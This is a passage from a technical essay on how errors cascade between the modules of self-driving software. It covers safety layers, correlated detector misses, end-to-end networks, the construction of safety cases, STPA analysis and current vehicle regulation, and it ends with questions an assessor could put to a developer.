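where k and b depend on the sensor and the software's settings. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.2 meters. The method is then certain to find an object 1 meter tall within 40 meters. A car that brakes at 5 meters per second squared can stop in that distance from 72 km/h, ignoring delays. For an object 0.4 meters tall, the distance falls to 10 meters and the safe speed to 36 km/h. The guarantee therefore holds only below a certain speed and for objects above a certain height.

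The drawback is that the car may stop needlessly. The safety layer has no information about lanes, so it may brake for a car parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026), which Sha coauthored, reduces this problem by letting the two layers share information.

When the safety layer rejects a plan, it first sends the obstacle's location to the main planner and requests another plan. It brakes only if the new plan also fails the check. The paper's first theorem states that the final action always satisfies the safety rules if the check never approves an unsafe action, a safe action is always available, and the car stays within the conditions for which engineers verified the layer.

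The safety layer in turn takes lane positions from the learned software. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

#### What the theorems allow

Errors in the learned software can enter the safety layer through the lane positions that the layer uses. Bansal and colleagues analyze this by drawing the stack as a graph in which each arrow is a dependency and passes on a fault with a fixed probability. They assume that the graph has no loops and that all paths end at a single module, such as the planner. The model covers one cycle of the software, so it leaves out how the car's motion changes what its sensors record next.

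By the second theorem, a failure in the obstacle detector doesn't reach the planner if the lane detector works. The safety layer can therefore use lane data without weakening its protection against a missed obstacle. The fourth theorem rules out using data from anything upstream of the obstacle detector, because one upstream fault could then disable both the detector and its backup.

If the lane and obstacle detectors both fail, none of the designs is guaranteed to be safe. Let a be the probability that the lane fault reaches the planner, b the probability that the obstacle fault would reach it without a safety layer, and c the probability that the lane fault disables the safety layer. The last column uses invented values of a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.2.

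| Design | Probability of a faulty plan | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned software alone | a + b − ab | 55% |
| With a separate safety layer | a | 10% |
| With a safety layer that uses lane data | a + bc − abc | 19% |

The third theorem shows that the last design always falls between the other two. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, but in this example it almost doubles the probability for a separate layer. The size of the increase depends on b and c, which they did not measure.

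How often both detectors fail together also matters. In the model, they are independent if neither uses the other's output, directly or through other modules, so they can still share a camera or an earlier processing step. In the main experiments, both outputs came from one trained network, and low sun that hides an obstacle from it may also hide the lane markings. The second theorem doesn't apply to that case.

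#### What the experiments tested

The researchers made the learned software ignore a parked obstacle and ran each design ten times in the CARLA simulator. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned software crashed every time, while both versions of the safety layer always stopped the car. With the obstacle in the next lane, there were no crashes, but the original safety layer let the car finish its route in only one of ten runs, compared with seven for the version with lane data. In a separate nuPlan test, requesting a new plan from the planner let the car complete 29 of 39 runs.

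Ten runs without a crash are weak evidence on their own, since they are compatible with a crash rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. The case for the design depends on the proofs, whose assumptions exclude sensor failures and most moving obstacles. The proofs cover a vehicle driving away from the car but not a pedestrian walking into its path, as happened in Tempe.

### What one shared cause does to two channels

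Suppose a car has two detection channels, such as a learned detector and a geometric one, and each misses 1 object in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object with probability

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸,

or once in 100 million objects.

If 1% of each channel's misses come from a cause that always affects both, such as a parked van that hides a child from every sensor, these shared misses have a probability of 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶, or about once in a million objects. The other misses still coincide about once in 100 million objects, so the total is about 1.01 in a million, which makes double misses about 100 times as common as they would be if all misses were independent.

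Shared misses also change which improvements are worth making. If engineers halve the misses that affect only the first channel, the total falls from about 1.010 to 1.005 in a million, but if they halve the shared misses, it falls by almost half. A third channel with its own separate weaknesses would hardly help, because the van would hide the child from it too.

The shared cause is easy to overlook in tests of a single channel. Out of a million objects, each channel misses about 100, and only one of those misses is shared. To convince an assessor that two channels are independent, developers need evidence about that shared miss.

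### Training the modules together

In joint training, engineers connect the modules into one network and adjust them together, so a bad driving path can lead to changes in the detector as well as the planner. The modules can exchange features, which are large sets of internal numbers, instead of short lists of boxes. Weak evidence of a pedestrian can then influence the path, even if a modular stack would have discarded it at the detector's threshold.

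Training the parts of a driving network together doesn't stop errors from spreading between them. In UniAD, a 2023 network with linked parts for mapping, motion prediction and planning, joint training had not taught the later parts to ignore bad input from the earlier ones. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) removed links from UniAD to see which ones helped. Without the link from mapping to motion prediction, the collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.40% to 0.30%, because the lane features on that link were noisy. Also removing a final step that adjusted the path using predicted obstacles lowered the rate to 0.13%.

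The researchers then built PARA-Drive, in which mapping, prediction and planning run side by side. Each part uses the same features, which represent the scene from above. The collision rate was 0.17%, and the network ran 2.77 times as fast as UniAD because the car could run the planner alone. The other parts were still needed in training. When the researchers trained a similar network without the task of predicting which areas would be occupied, its collision rate rose from 0.20% to 0.64%.

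These figures are weak evidence about safety because the networks never drove. The researchers compared planned paths with recorded traffic, so a bad plan couldn't affect what the cameras recorded next. A small model with no camera input, which used only the car's own motion and past path, had a collision rate of 0.20%, half of UniAD's. Yet its paths left the road or the correct lane more often than those of the other networks, and its collision rate in turns and lane changes was 0.94%. In those scenes, PARA-Drive's rate was 0.14%, only slightly lower than UniAD's 0.15%.

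PARA-Drive removes the chain between modules, but the modules rely on shared features, which creates a common cause of failure. If those features contain no trace of a pedestrian, the prediction module won't show her and the planner won't avoid her. Counterfactual replay also becomes less useful. The planner doesn't use the predicted boxes, so an engineer who corrects a box and reruns the scene will get the same path.

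#### Does an end-to-end network remove cascades or hide them?

An end-to-end network avoids the loss of information at handovers between modules, but its errors are harder to trace. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, October 2026) reviews this tradeoff and proposes twelve yes-or-no questions for choosing a design. A need to trace failures to a component counts in favor of a modular design. The answers matched the actual design of four out of ten published systems and partly matched three more. This is some evidence of how developers choose, but the review includes no new driving tests and can't show which design crashes less.

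*Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), a General Motors company article from March, describes a design in which shared networks process the sensor data and separate parts turn the results into readable tracks and maps. The path generator uses both these readable outputs and the networks' internal features. Guardrails then check the path against physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal, who directs onboard autonomy at General Motors, expects failures to be easier to attribute in this design than in a pure end-to-end network.

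The article gives no measurements, and two features of the design could limit the benefit. First, a wrong track may affect the path directly, or the error behind it may reach the path through the internal features, so correcting the track wouldn't necessarily correct the path. Second, the guardrails can use the readable outputs. If the shared networks miss a pedestrian, a guardrail that relies on their map of free space may approve a path through her. A geometric detector with its own processing, as in Perception Simplex, might still detect her.

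The evidence therefore better supports the objection that end-to-end networks hide cascades than the claim that they remove them. These networks do prevent one kind of cascade, in which a threshold or a short message discards something the planner needed. But errors can still pass from one part of a trained network to another, as UniAD's noisy lane features show. Weng and colleagues could find that link only because UniAD had named parts to disconnect. A network without such parts could contain the same kind of error, and researchers would have no obvious place to look for it.

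Engineers can still monitor the network's final path. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares ways to predict which of UniAD's plans will end in a collision. One common method runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the results vary. Given one plan that leads to a collision and one that doesn't, it rated the dangerous plan as riskier only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best monitor, trained for the task, did so 90% of the time. A car could slow down when the monitor gives a warning, but engineers would still have to find out what went wrong inside the network.

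## What cascades do to the argument of a safety case

Monitors and safety layers can stop some cascades, but a developer still has to persuade an assessor that the remaining risk is acceptable. Cascades make it harder to infer a safety case's top claim about the car from its smaller claims about modules.

### A safety case for stopping for pedestrians

Suppose a robotaxi drives in a city at up to 50 km/h. Its developer claims that the car stops for anyone in its path whenever braking can still prevent a collision, with at most one exception in 10 million hours of driving. The table lists invented claims for the car's five modules.

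| Module | Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector | Misses a visible pedestrian in at most 1 frame in 1,000 and places her within 0.3 m | Labeled recordings |
| Tracker | Keeps a track through gaps of up to 0.3 s | Recordings with frames removed |
| Prediction | Given a correct track, forecasts her position 2 s ahead to within 1 m in 99% of cases | Hand-corrected tracks |
| Planning | Stops if the forecast comes within 1 m of the car's path | Simulation |
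| Control | Reaches the requested braking within 0.2 s | Test track |

Even if all five claims are true, the top claim follows only under some further assumptions:

1. Modules that meet these requirements are good enough together.
2. Each module's inputs on the road resemble the inputs in its tests.
3. Errors are independent, both from frame to frame and from module to module.
4. The evidence describes the software that is in the car now.

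A cascade can break any of them.

### Five true claims and a collision

In one example, a woman will be just inside the edge of the car's path in two seconds. The detector places her 0.3 meters too far from the car, which its requirement allows, and this shifts her whole forecast path 0.3 meters away as well. The prediction module adds another 1 meter of error, also within its requirement, so the forecast puts her 1.3 meters outside the car's path. The planner stops only for forecasts within 1 meter of the path, so the car hits her unless a later forecast corrects the error in time, even though every module performed as claimed.

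A wider margin in the planner would help, but 1.3 meters may not be enough. When positions are measured half a second apart, the amplification described earlier can turn a 0.3 meter error into a 1.2 meter error in a two-second forecast. Adding the prediction module's own 1 meter error brings the total to 2.2 meters. A car with a margin that wide would stop for many people who are just standing on the curb. The engineers would probably have to tighten the requirement for the detector or the tracker instead, and they can't tell which by looking at one module.

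### Inputs that were not in the tests

The evidence for the prediction module came from hand-corrected tracks. Suppose its forecasts are good enough 99% of the time on those tracks, but only 80% of the time when the tracker has just lost a person and found her again. If 1% of tracks are of the second kind, the overall figure is 98.8%, almost the same as 99%. But the module fails 20 times as often on these tracks, and they are common around parked vans and in crowds, where people step out unexpectedly.

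The developer could retest the prediction module on the tracker's real output. The claim would then cover the two modules together, so the developer would have to repeat the test whenever either one changed.

### The same score with and without bursts

The detector misses 1 frame in 1,000 at 10 frames a second. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses ten particular frames in a row is

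(10⁻³)¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰.

If all misses come in bursts of ten, a detector with the same score has one burst per 10,000 frames, which means a one-second gap about every 17 minutes that a pedestrian is in view.

The effect of such a gap depends on when it occurs. Suppose a woman steps out so late that the car has only four frames in which to detect her and start braking. A ten-frame burst covers all four if it begins on any of seven frames, which has a probability of 7 in 10,000.

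| | Independent misses | Bursts of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frames missed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Ten misses in a row | Practically never | Every 17 minutes |
| All four critical frames missed | 1 in a trillion | 7 in 10,000 |

Real detectors fall between the two columns, probably much closer to the right-hand one, because low sun or an unusual posture lasts for many frames, and so does the miss it causes. The claim about the tracker doesn't help, because it covers gaps of 0.3 seconds and the woman has only just appeared.

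Bursts also make the score less certain. In 100,000 test frames, engineers would expect about 100 misses. That count typically varies by about 10% if the misses are independent, but by about 32% if they come in ten bursts of ten, as though the engineers had collected a tenth of the data.

### Working back from the top claim

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by deriving the detector's requirement from the top claim instead of from a score that is easy to measure. To do this, they would run the calculation by Oboril and colleagues in reverse, from an acceptable collision rate to an acceptable error rate.

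Suppose someone steps out with only four frames to spare once every 100 hours of driving. The top claim allows one collision in 10 million hours, so the detector may miss all four frames in at most 1 in 100,000 of these encounters, even if nothing else ever goes wrong. With independent misses, the acceptable miss rate p follows from

p⁴ = 10⁻⁵,

which gives 5.6%, or about one frame in 18. With bursts of ten, the detector may have only one burst in 700,000 frames, which is a miss rate of one frame in 70,000. The same top claim therefore leads to requirements that differ by a factor of about 4,000, depending on how the misses cluster.

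The requirement also depends on the planner. If the woman steps out 21.6 meters ahead, a car that brakes at 6 meters per second squared has 0.4 seconds to spare at 50 km/h and 1.9 seconds at 30 km/h. At the lower speed, it would still have 0.9 seconds after a ten-frame burst. A planner that slows down beside parked vans could therefore make the detector's bursts harmless in this situation, but a later update that makes the car pass the vans faster would make them dangerous again.

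This kind of derivation can save a lot of testing. A limit of one burst in 700,000 frames equals about one burst per 19 hours with a pedestrian in view. At 95% confidence, 58 such hours without a burst would support that limit, while testing the top claim directly would take 30 million hours of driving without a collision. But the 58 hours support the top claim only if the figure of one encounter per 100 hours is right and the other modules' errors stay within their share of the risk.

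### Evidence that expires with an update

Suppose the detector's misses were scattered, and an update halves them to 1 frame in 2,000, but the remaining misses come in bursts of ten. The detector now comfortably meets its requirement, but one-second gaps, which almost never happened before, occur about once in every 33 minutes that a pedestrian is in view. The message format hasn't changed, so an interface check would find no problem. The tracker's claim about gaps of 0.3 seconds is still true, but it doesn't cover these longer gaps.

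An update to one module can invalidate evidence about unchanged modules. Waymo's school bus recall is a likely example, in which a new prediction method exposed the car to an old priority rule. As a precaution, engineers can store the versions of all upstream modules with every test result, so that they can see which tests to repeat after an update.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that AI applications often depend on models that a third party maintains and may change without notice. The owner then can't assume that the configuration in the safety case stays fixed. A carmaker that buys its detector from a supplier could face the same problem unless the contract gives it control over updates.

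*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) proposes a life cycle for the safety argument. Developers would start the argument with the first concept for the car, revise it during development, and monitor and update it after release. The proposal is partly a response to liability, since a company that faces a claim after a crash will have to defend its reasoning again.

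### What the standards cover

Different standards deal with different parts of a cascade.

| Standard | Subject |
| --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from limits in perception, decisions or specifications, with nothing broken |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles, including their boundaries and interfaces |
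| UL 4600 | The safety case itself, for the vehicle, its infrastructure and the processes around it |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Safety of the whole automated driving system, from design to the period after release |

ISO 26262 addresses propagation by requiring developers to analyze cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another element to fail, along with common-cause failures. A failure here means that an element stops behaving as intended, so a detector that misses 1 frame in 1,000, as its requirement allows, has not failed.

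Such misses fall under ISO 21448. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) makes a similar distinction. It uses "functional safety" for hazards caused by malfunctions and "operational safety" for hazards that occur without a system fault, and gives a missed detection as an example of the latter.

A cascade can involve both a malfunction and a performance limit. For example, a lidar slipping in its mount is a malfunction. It shifts the detector's bounding boxes by a few centimeters, which may still be within the detector's requirement, but the forecast then falls outside the planner's margin. If one team handles malfunctions and another handles performance limits, each could leave this sequence to the other.

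The newer standards are meant to take a broader view. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) calls the two older ones insufficient for highly automated cars and presents UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 as complements to them. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, ISO/TS 5083 covers level 3 cars, where a person may have to take over, and level 4 cars, where no one has to within the car's operational design domain. It is guidance and exempts systems already in use or development when it came out.

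It also matters when the argument is written. Loba and colleagues cite a view that ISO 26262 can be read as treating the argument as "something to complete just before deployment", while UL 4600 can be read as basing development on the safety case. They add that ISO 26262 lets engineers return to earlier steps. A company that writes its argument last tends to fit it to the evidence it already has. In the pedestrian example, that evidence would be the per-frame score, because every detector team measures it.

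### Looking for unsafe interactions

Engineers build a traditional fault tree by starting from an accident and looking for combinations of component failures that could cause it. If they know how likely each failure is, they can calculate the probability of the accident. This method works poorly for the woman at the edge of the car's path, because no component failed and there are no failure probabilities to combine.

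System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that control the car. For each command, such as braking, analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe, then look for sequences of events that could cause each one. The following examples apply STPA to the pedestrian case.

| How braking can be unsafe | A possible cause with every module within its requirement |
| --- | --- |
| The car doesn't brake | The forecast is 1.3 m outside the path and the planner's margin is 1 m |
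| It brakes when it shouldn't | Steam produces enough laser points to pass as a pedestrian |
| It brakes too late | The message waits for the next cycle at every module |
| It stops braking too soon | A one-second gap outlasts the tracker's limit, and the planner speeds up again |

Each cause leads to a new requirement. For the last cause, the requirement might be that after a tracked pedestrian vanishes, the planner must not release the brakes until another sensor shows that the space is empty. This requirement concerns the link between the tracker and the planner, so engineers could easily miss it if they examined the two modules separately.

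#### Opening up a trained network

Ordinary STPA treats an entire trained network as one controller, which hides the interactions inside it. Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) try to solve this in *UniSTPA* by analyzing the commands and data that pass between a jointly trained network's named parts for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. They also extend the analysis to data collection, training and testing.

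Their case study is a level 3 system for highways. They give 14 representative unsafe actions, 11 of which arise before the car is deployed. In one, the developers leave heavy weaving traffic at highway ramps out of the training scenarios. In another, the network learns to predict lane changes inaccurately. They trace this inaccuracy to four possible causes, including delays between modules that make a prediction out of date by the time the planner uses it. They therefore require a fast way to share information between the modules.

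A list of component failures would probably leave out this sort of cascade. But the requirement doesn't state how fast is fast enough, and the analysis doesn't estimate how often the delay occurs or how often it would cause a crash. Kou and colleagues plan to add quantitative methods later. They base their claim that UniSTPA finds more than older methods on this one case and on their own ratings. In those ratings, UniSTPA does best on most criteria but has a high cost.

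STPA is best suited to finding which interactions to test. Error injection can then measure how often those interactions lead to unsafe behavior. STPA needs named components to analyze, so it would offer less insight into a network that maps camera images directly to steering commands.

### Arguing from the whole car's record

A developer could avoid most of the assumptions in the example by arguing from the car's driving record. That record already includes delays, bursts and masked errors in the proportions in which they occur on the road. For example, Waymo's cars have a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers.

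Legal definitions often use the same terms. The European Commission defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. On this view, a module's error rate matters only through its effect on the car's safety, and a company with a good record shouldn't have to explain every step inside the software.

This position is more attractive for large networks because, Lee and colleagues argue, safety arguments based on understanding each component can't fully apply to them. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) instead built a safety case for SimLingo, a driving system that combines camera images with instructions in ordinary language. They divided the case by function, such as rejecting dangerous instructions, and by situation, such as reversing or crossing an intersection.

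That division doesn't get rid of cascades. Another function in the case is to process camera information properly. If the system overlooks a pedestrian in the image, it may accept an instruction to speed up that it would otherwise have rejected. The claims about the two functions depend on each other just as claims about two modules would.

The main weakness of the whole-car argument is that the record comes from past software on past roads. The record also accumulates slowly. At an average of 15 mph, Waymo's 270 million miles would amount to 18 million hours, fewer than the 30 million crash-free hours needed for the top claim in the example.

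Supporters can reply that near misses are much more common than crashes, so a new version soon builds up a useful record. The European Commission made a related argument in an October 2026 paper for a UN working group, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Researchers tested simple warning measures on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, distance to the vehicle ahead would identify the crash about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%.

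This reply works best for familiar kinds of crash. For example, no one could have predicted from the distance to the vehicle ahead that Cruise's robotaxi would stop and then drag a woman along the street.

### Arguing module by module

The modular argument can reveal a problem before anyone drives. The developer in the example needed 58 hours of recordings to test for dangerous bursts, and a failed test would have traced the problem to the detector. Loba and colleagues also object to the idea that a company can establish safety by scaling up its testing after development ends. They want the argument and the car to be developed together, so that the company can still change the design if doubts about the argument arise.

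One objection to a modular safety case is that the car may still crash when every module works, a possibility that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's bound does not cover. Defenders of the modular approach can answer that the safety case should also treat the assumptions joining the modules as claims and support them with evidence. For example, a developer could insert one-second gaps into thousands of varied crossings and measure how often the car still stops. This answers the objection well, but only for interactions that someone has anticipated.

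A company with a large fleet should use its driving record to support the top-level safety claim for the software version that drove those miles, and module evidence to support the claim that the next version is at least as safe. The second claim requires showing that the changed module's errors don't last longer, aren't larger and are no more likely to coincide with other errors than before. This is a smaller task than proving safety from scratch. A company without a fleet record can't rely on this comparison, so its assumptions about how module evidence combines into a system-level claim deserve the most scrutiny.

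### Writing the doubts into the case

Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, gives these assumptions a fixed place in the argument. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Besides claims, arguments and evidence, Assurance 2.0 has side claims, which justify a step in the reasoning, and defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. The developer has to resolve each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

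The method allows five kinds of step: making a claim more concrete, replacing it with an equivalent one, breaking it into parts, calculating something from it, or supporting it with evidence. Two of these are especially vulnerable to cascades.

| Step in the pedestrian case | Side claim | Defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break the top claim into five module claims | If all five hold, the car stops in time | Permitted errors add up to 1.3 m and the margin is 1 m |
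| Calculate 10⁻³⁰ for a one-second gap | Misses are independent | Misses come in bursts |

Stating the side claim in the second row lets an assessor ask for the data on consecutive misses. Without that claim, a reader would see only a good test score followed by a correct calculation.

Recording doubts doesn't guarantee that anyone finds the right ones. Chen and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 lacks a standard way to check that a case is complete. They propose templates that divide the work into requirements, testing and the period after release, then consider people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment in each phase. They want the resulting claims to be mutually exclusive. This helps keep a large case orderly, but a cascade involves several claims at once, so it may not fit under any one of them. An STPA study of the same car would be a useful source of defeaters.

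### Which rules require a safety case

The most important new rules are the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, which the United Nations adopted on June 24, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, mainly under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States.

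Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on July 30. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

Both texts rely on a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the UN forum that the texts depend more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers need audited safety management and have to show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible (UN News, 2026). Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* describes the benchmark as a competent and careful human driver.

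GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the global regulation as requiring a manufacturer's safety case to show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. A developer could support this claim about the whole car with evidence about individual modules, but the summary doesn't mention module error rates or evidence about how errors pass between modules.

#### Europe

The EU's 2022 rules require documents showing that a fully automated vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The application form includes the system's functions, a diagram of its software and an overview of its interconnections. It also includes the manufacturer's explanation of how the car stays safe when something fails. An authority can use these entries to see where an error might spread, but a diagram doesn't show how often errors spread.

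In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for cars that park themselves. The tests cover the whole car's behavior. In one, testers put the smallest relevant object in the car's path in up to eight kinds of places, such as behind a curve on a ramp, and the car has to stop.

A detector whose errors come in bursts would probably pass scenario tests. If each placement left the car four frames to react, the detector in the example would pass all eight placements more than 99% of the time. Scenario tests are good at finding errors that happen every time, but they can easily miss dangerous bursts, which are rare.

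#### The United States

The United States has no comparable federal requirement so far. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for adopting the UN text, in whole or in part, but may decline if it tells the UN forum why. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and the public can comment until July 31, 2027.

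A binding federal rule may not be a priority for NHTSA. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the agency spent the first half of 2026 pursuing regulatory relief for manufacturers, including by looking for old standards that no longer serve a safety purpose.

#### What the UN groups still have to settle

Work on the UN rules continues, and several of the open questions resemble the problems in the pedestrian example. British officials have found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision. They have also looked at approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, which would spare suppliers repeated assessments. A driving system and a car from different companies are two modules with an interface, and the difficulties the officials list include splitting the requirements, suppliers who withhold information and unclear legal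 responsibility.

Japan has asked the group to consider whether end-to-end networks need separate rules, partly because the root cause of an accident is hard to find when a vehicle uses one. If that leads to a requirement for traceable intermediate outputs, the requirement would be a step toward module-level evidence.

### Questions for the developer

Until rules ask for such evidence, it is largely up to the assessor to request it. These questions would be a good start:

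1. How often does the detector miss the same person for two frames in a row, for five and for ten? A miss rate per frame doesn't answer this.
2. What inputs did you use to test each module? If they were hand-corrected, how much worse are the results with the real output of the module before it?
3. If every module makes the largest error its requirement allows, does the car still stop? Please show the calculation.
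4. Which errors did you inject, and did you include the moments just after a pedestrian appears?
5. Which modules share a sensor, a network or training data, and how often have you seen them err together?
6. Which errors does the car regularly survive, and which module absorbs them? What happens to the safety case if you change that module?
7. After the last update, which old test results did you throw out? If the answer is only those of the updated module, ask how the developer knows that its errors still look the same to the modules downstream.
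8. When you last traced a failure to a module, how did you rule out the ones before it?
9. Which doubts about the argument have you accepted without resolving them, and who signed off on that decision?
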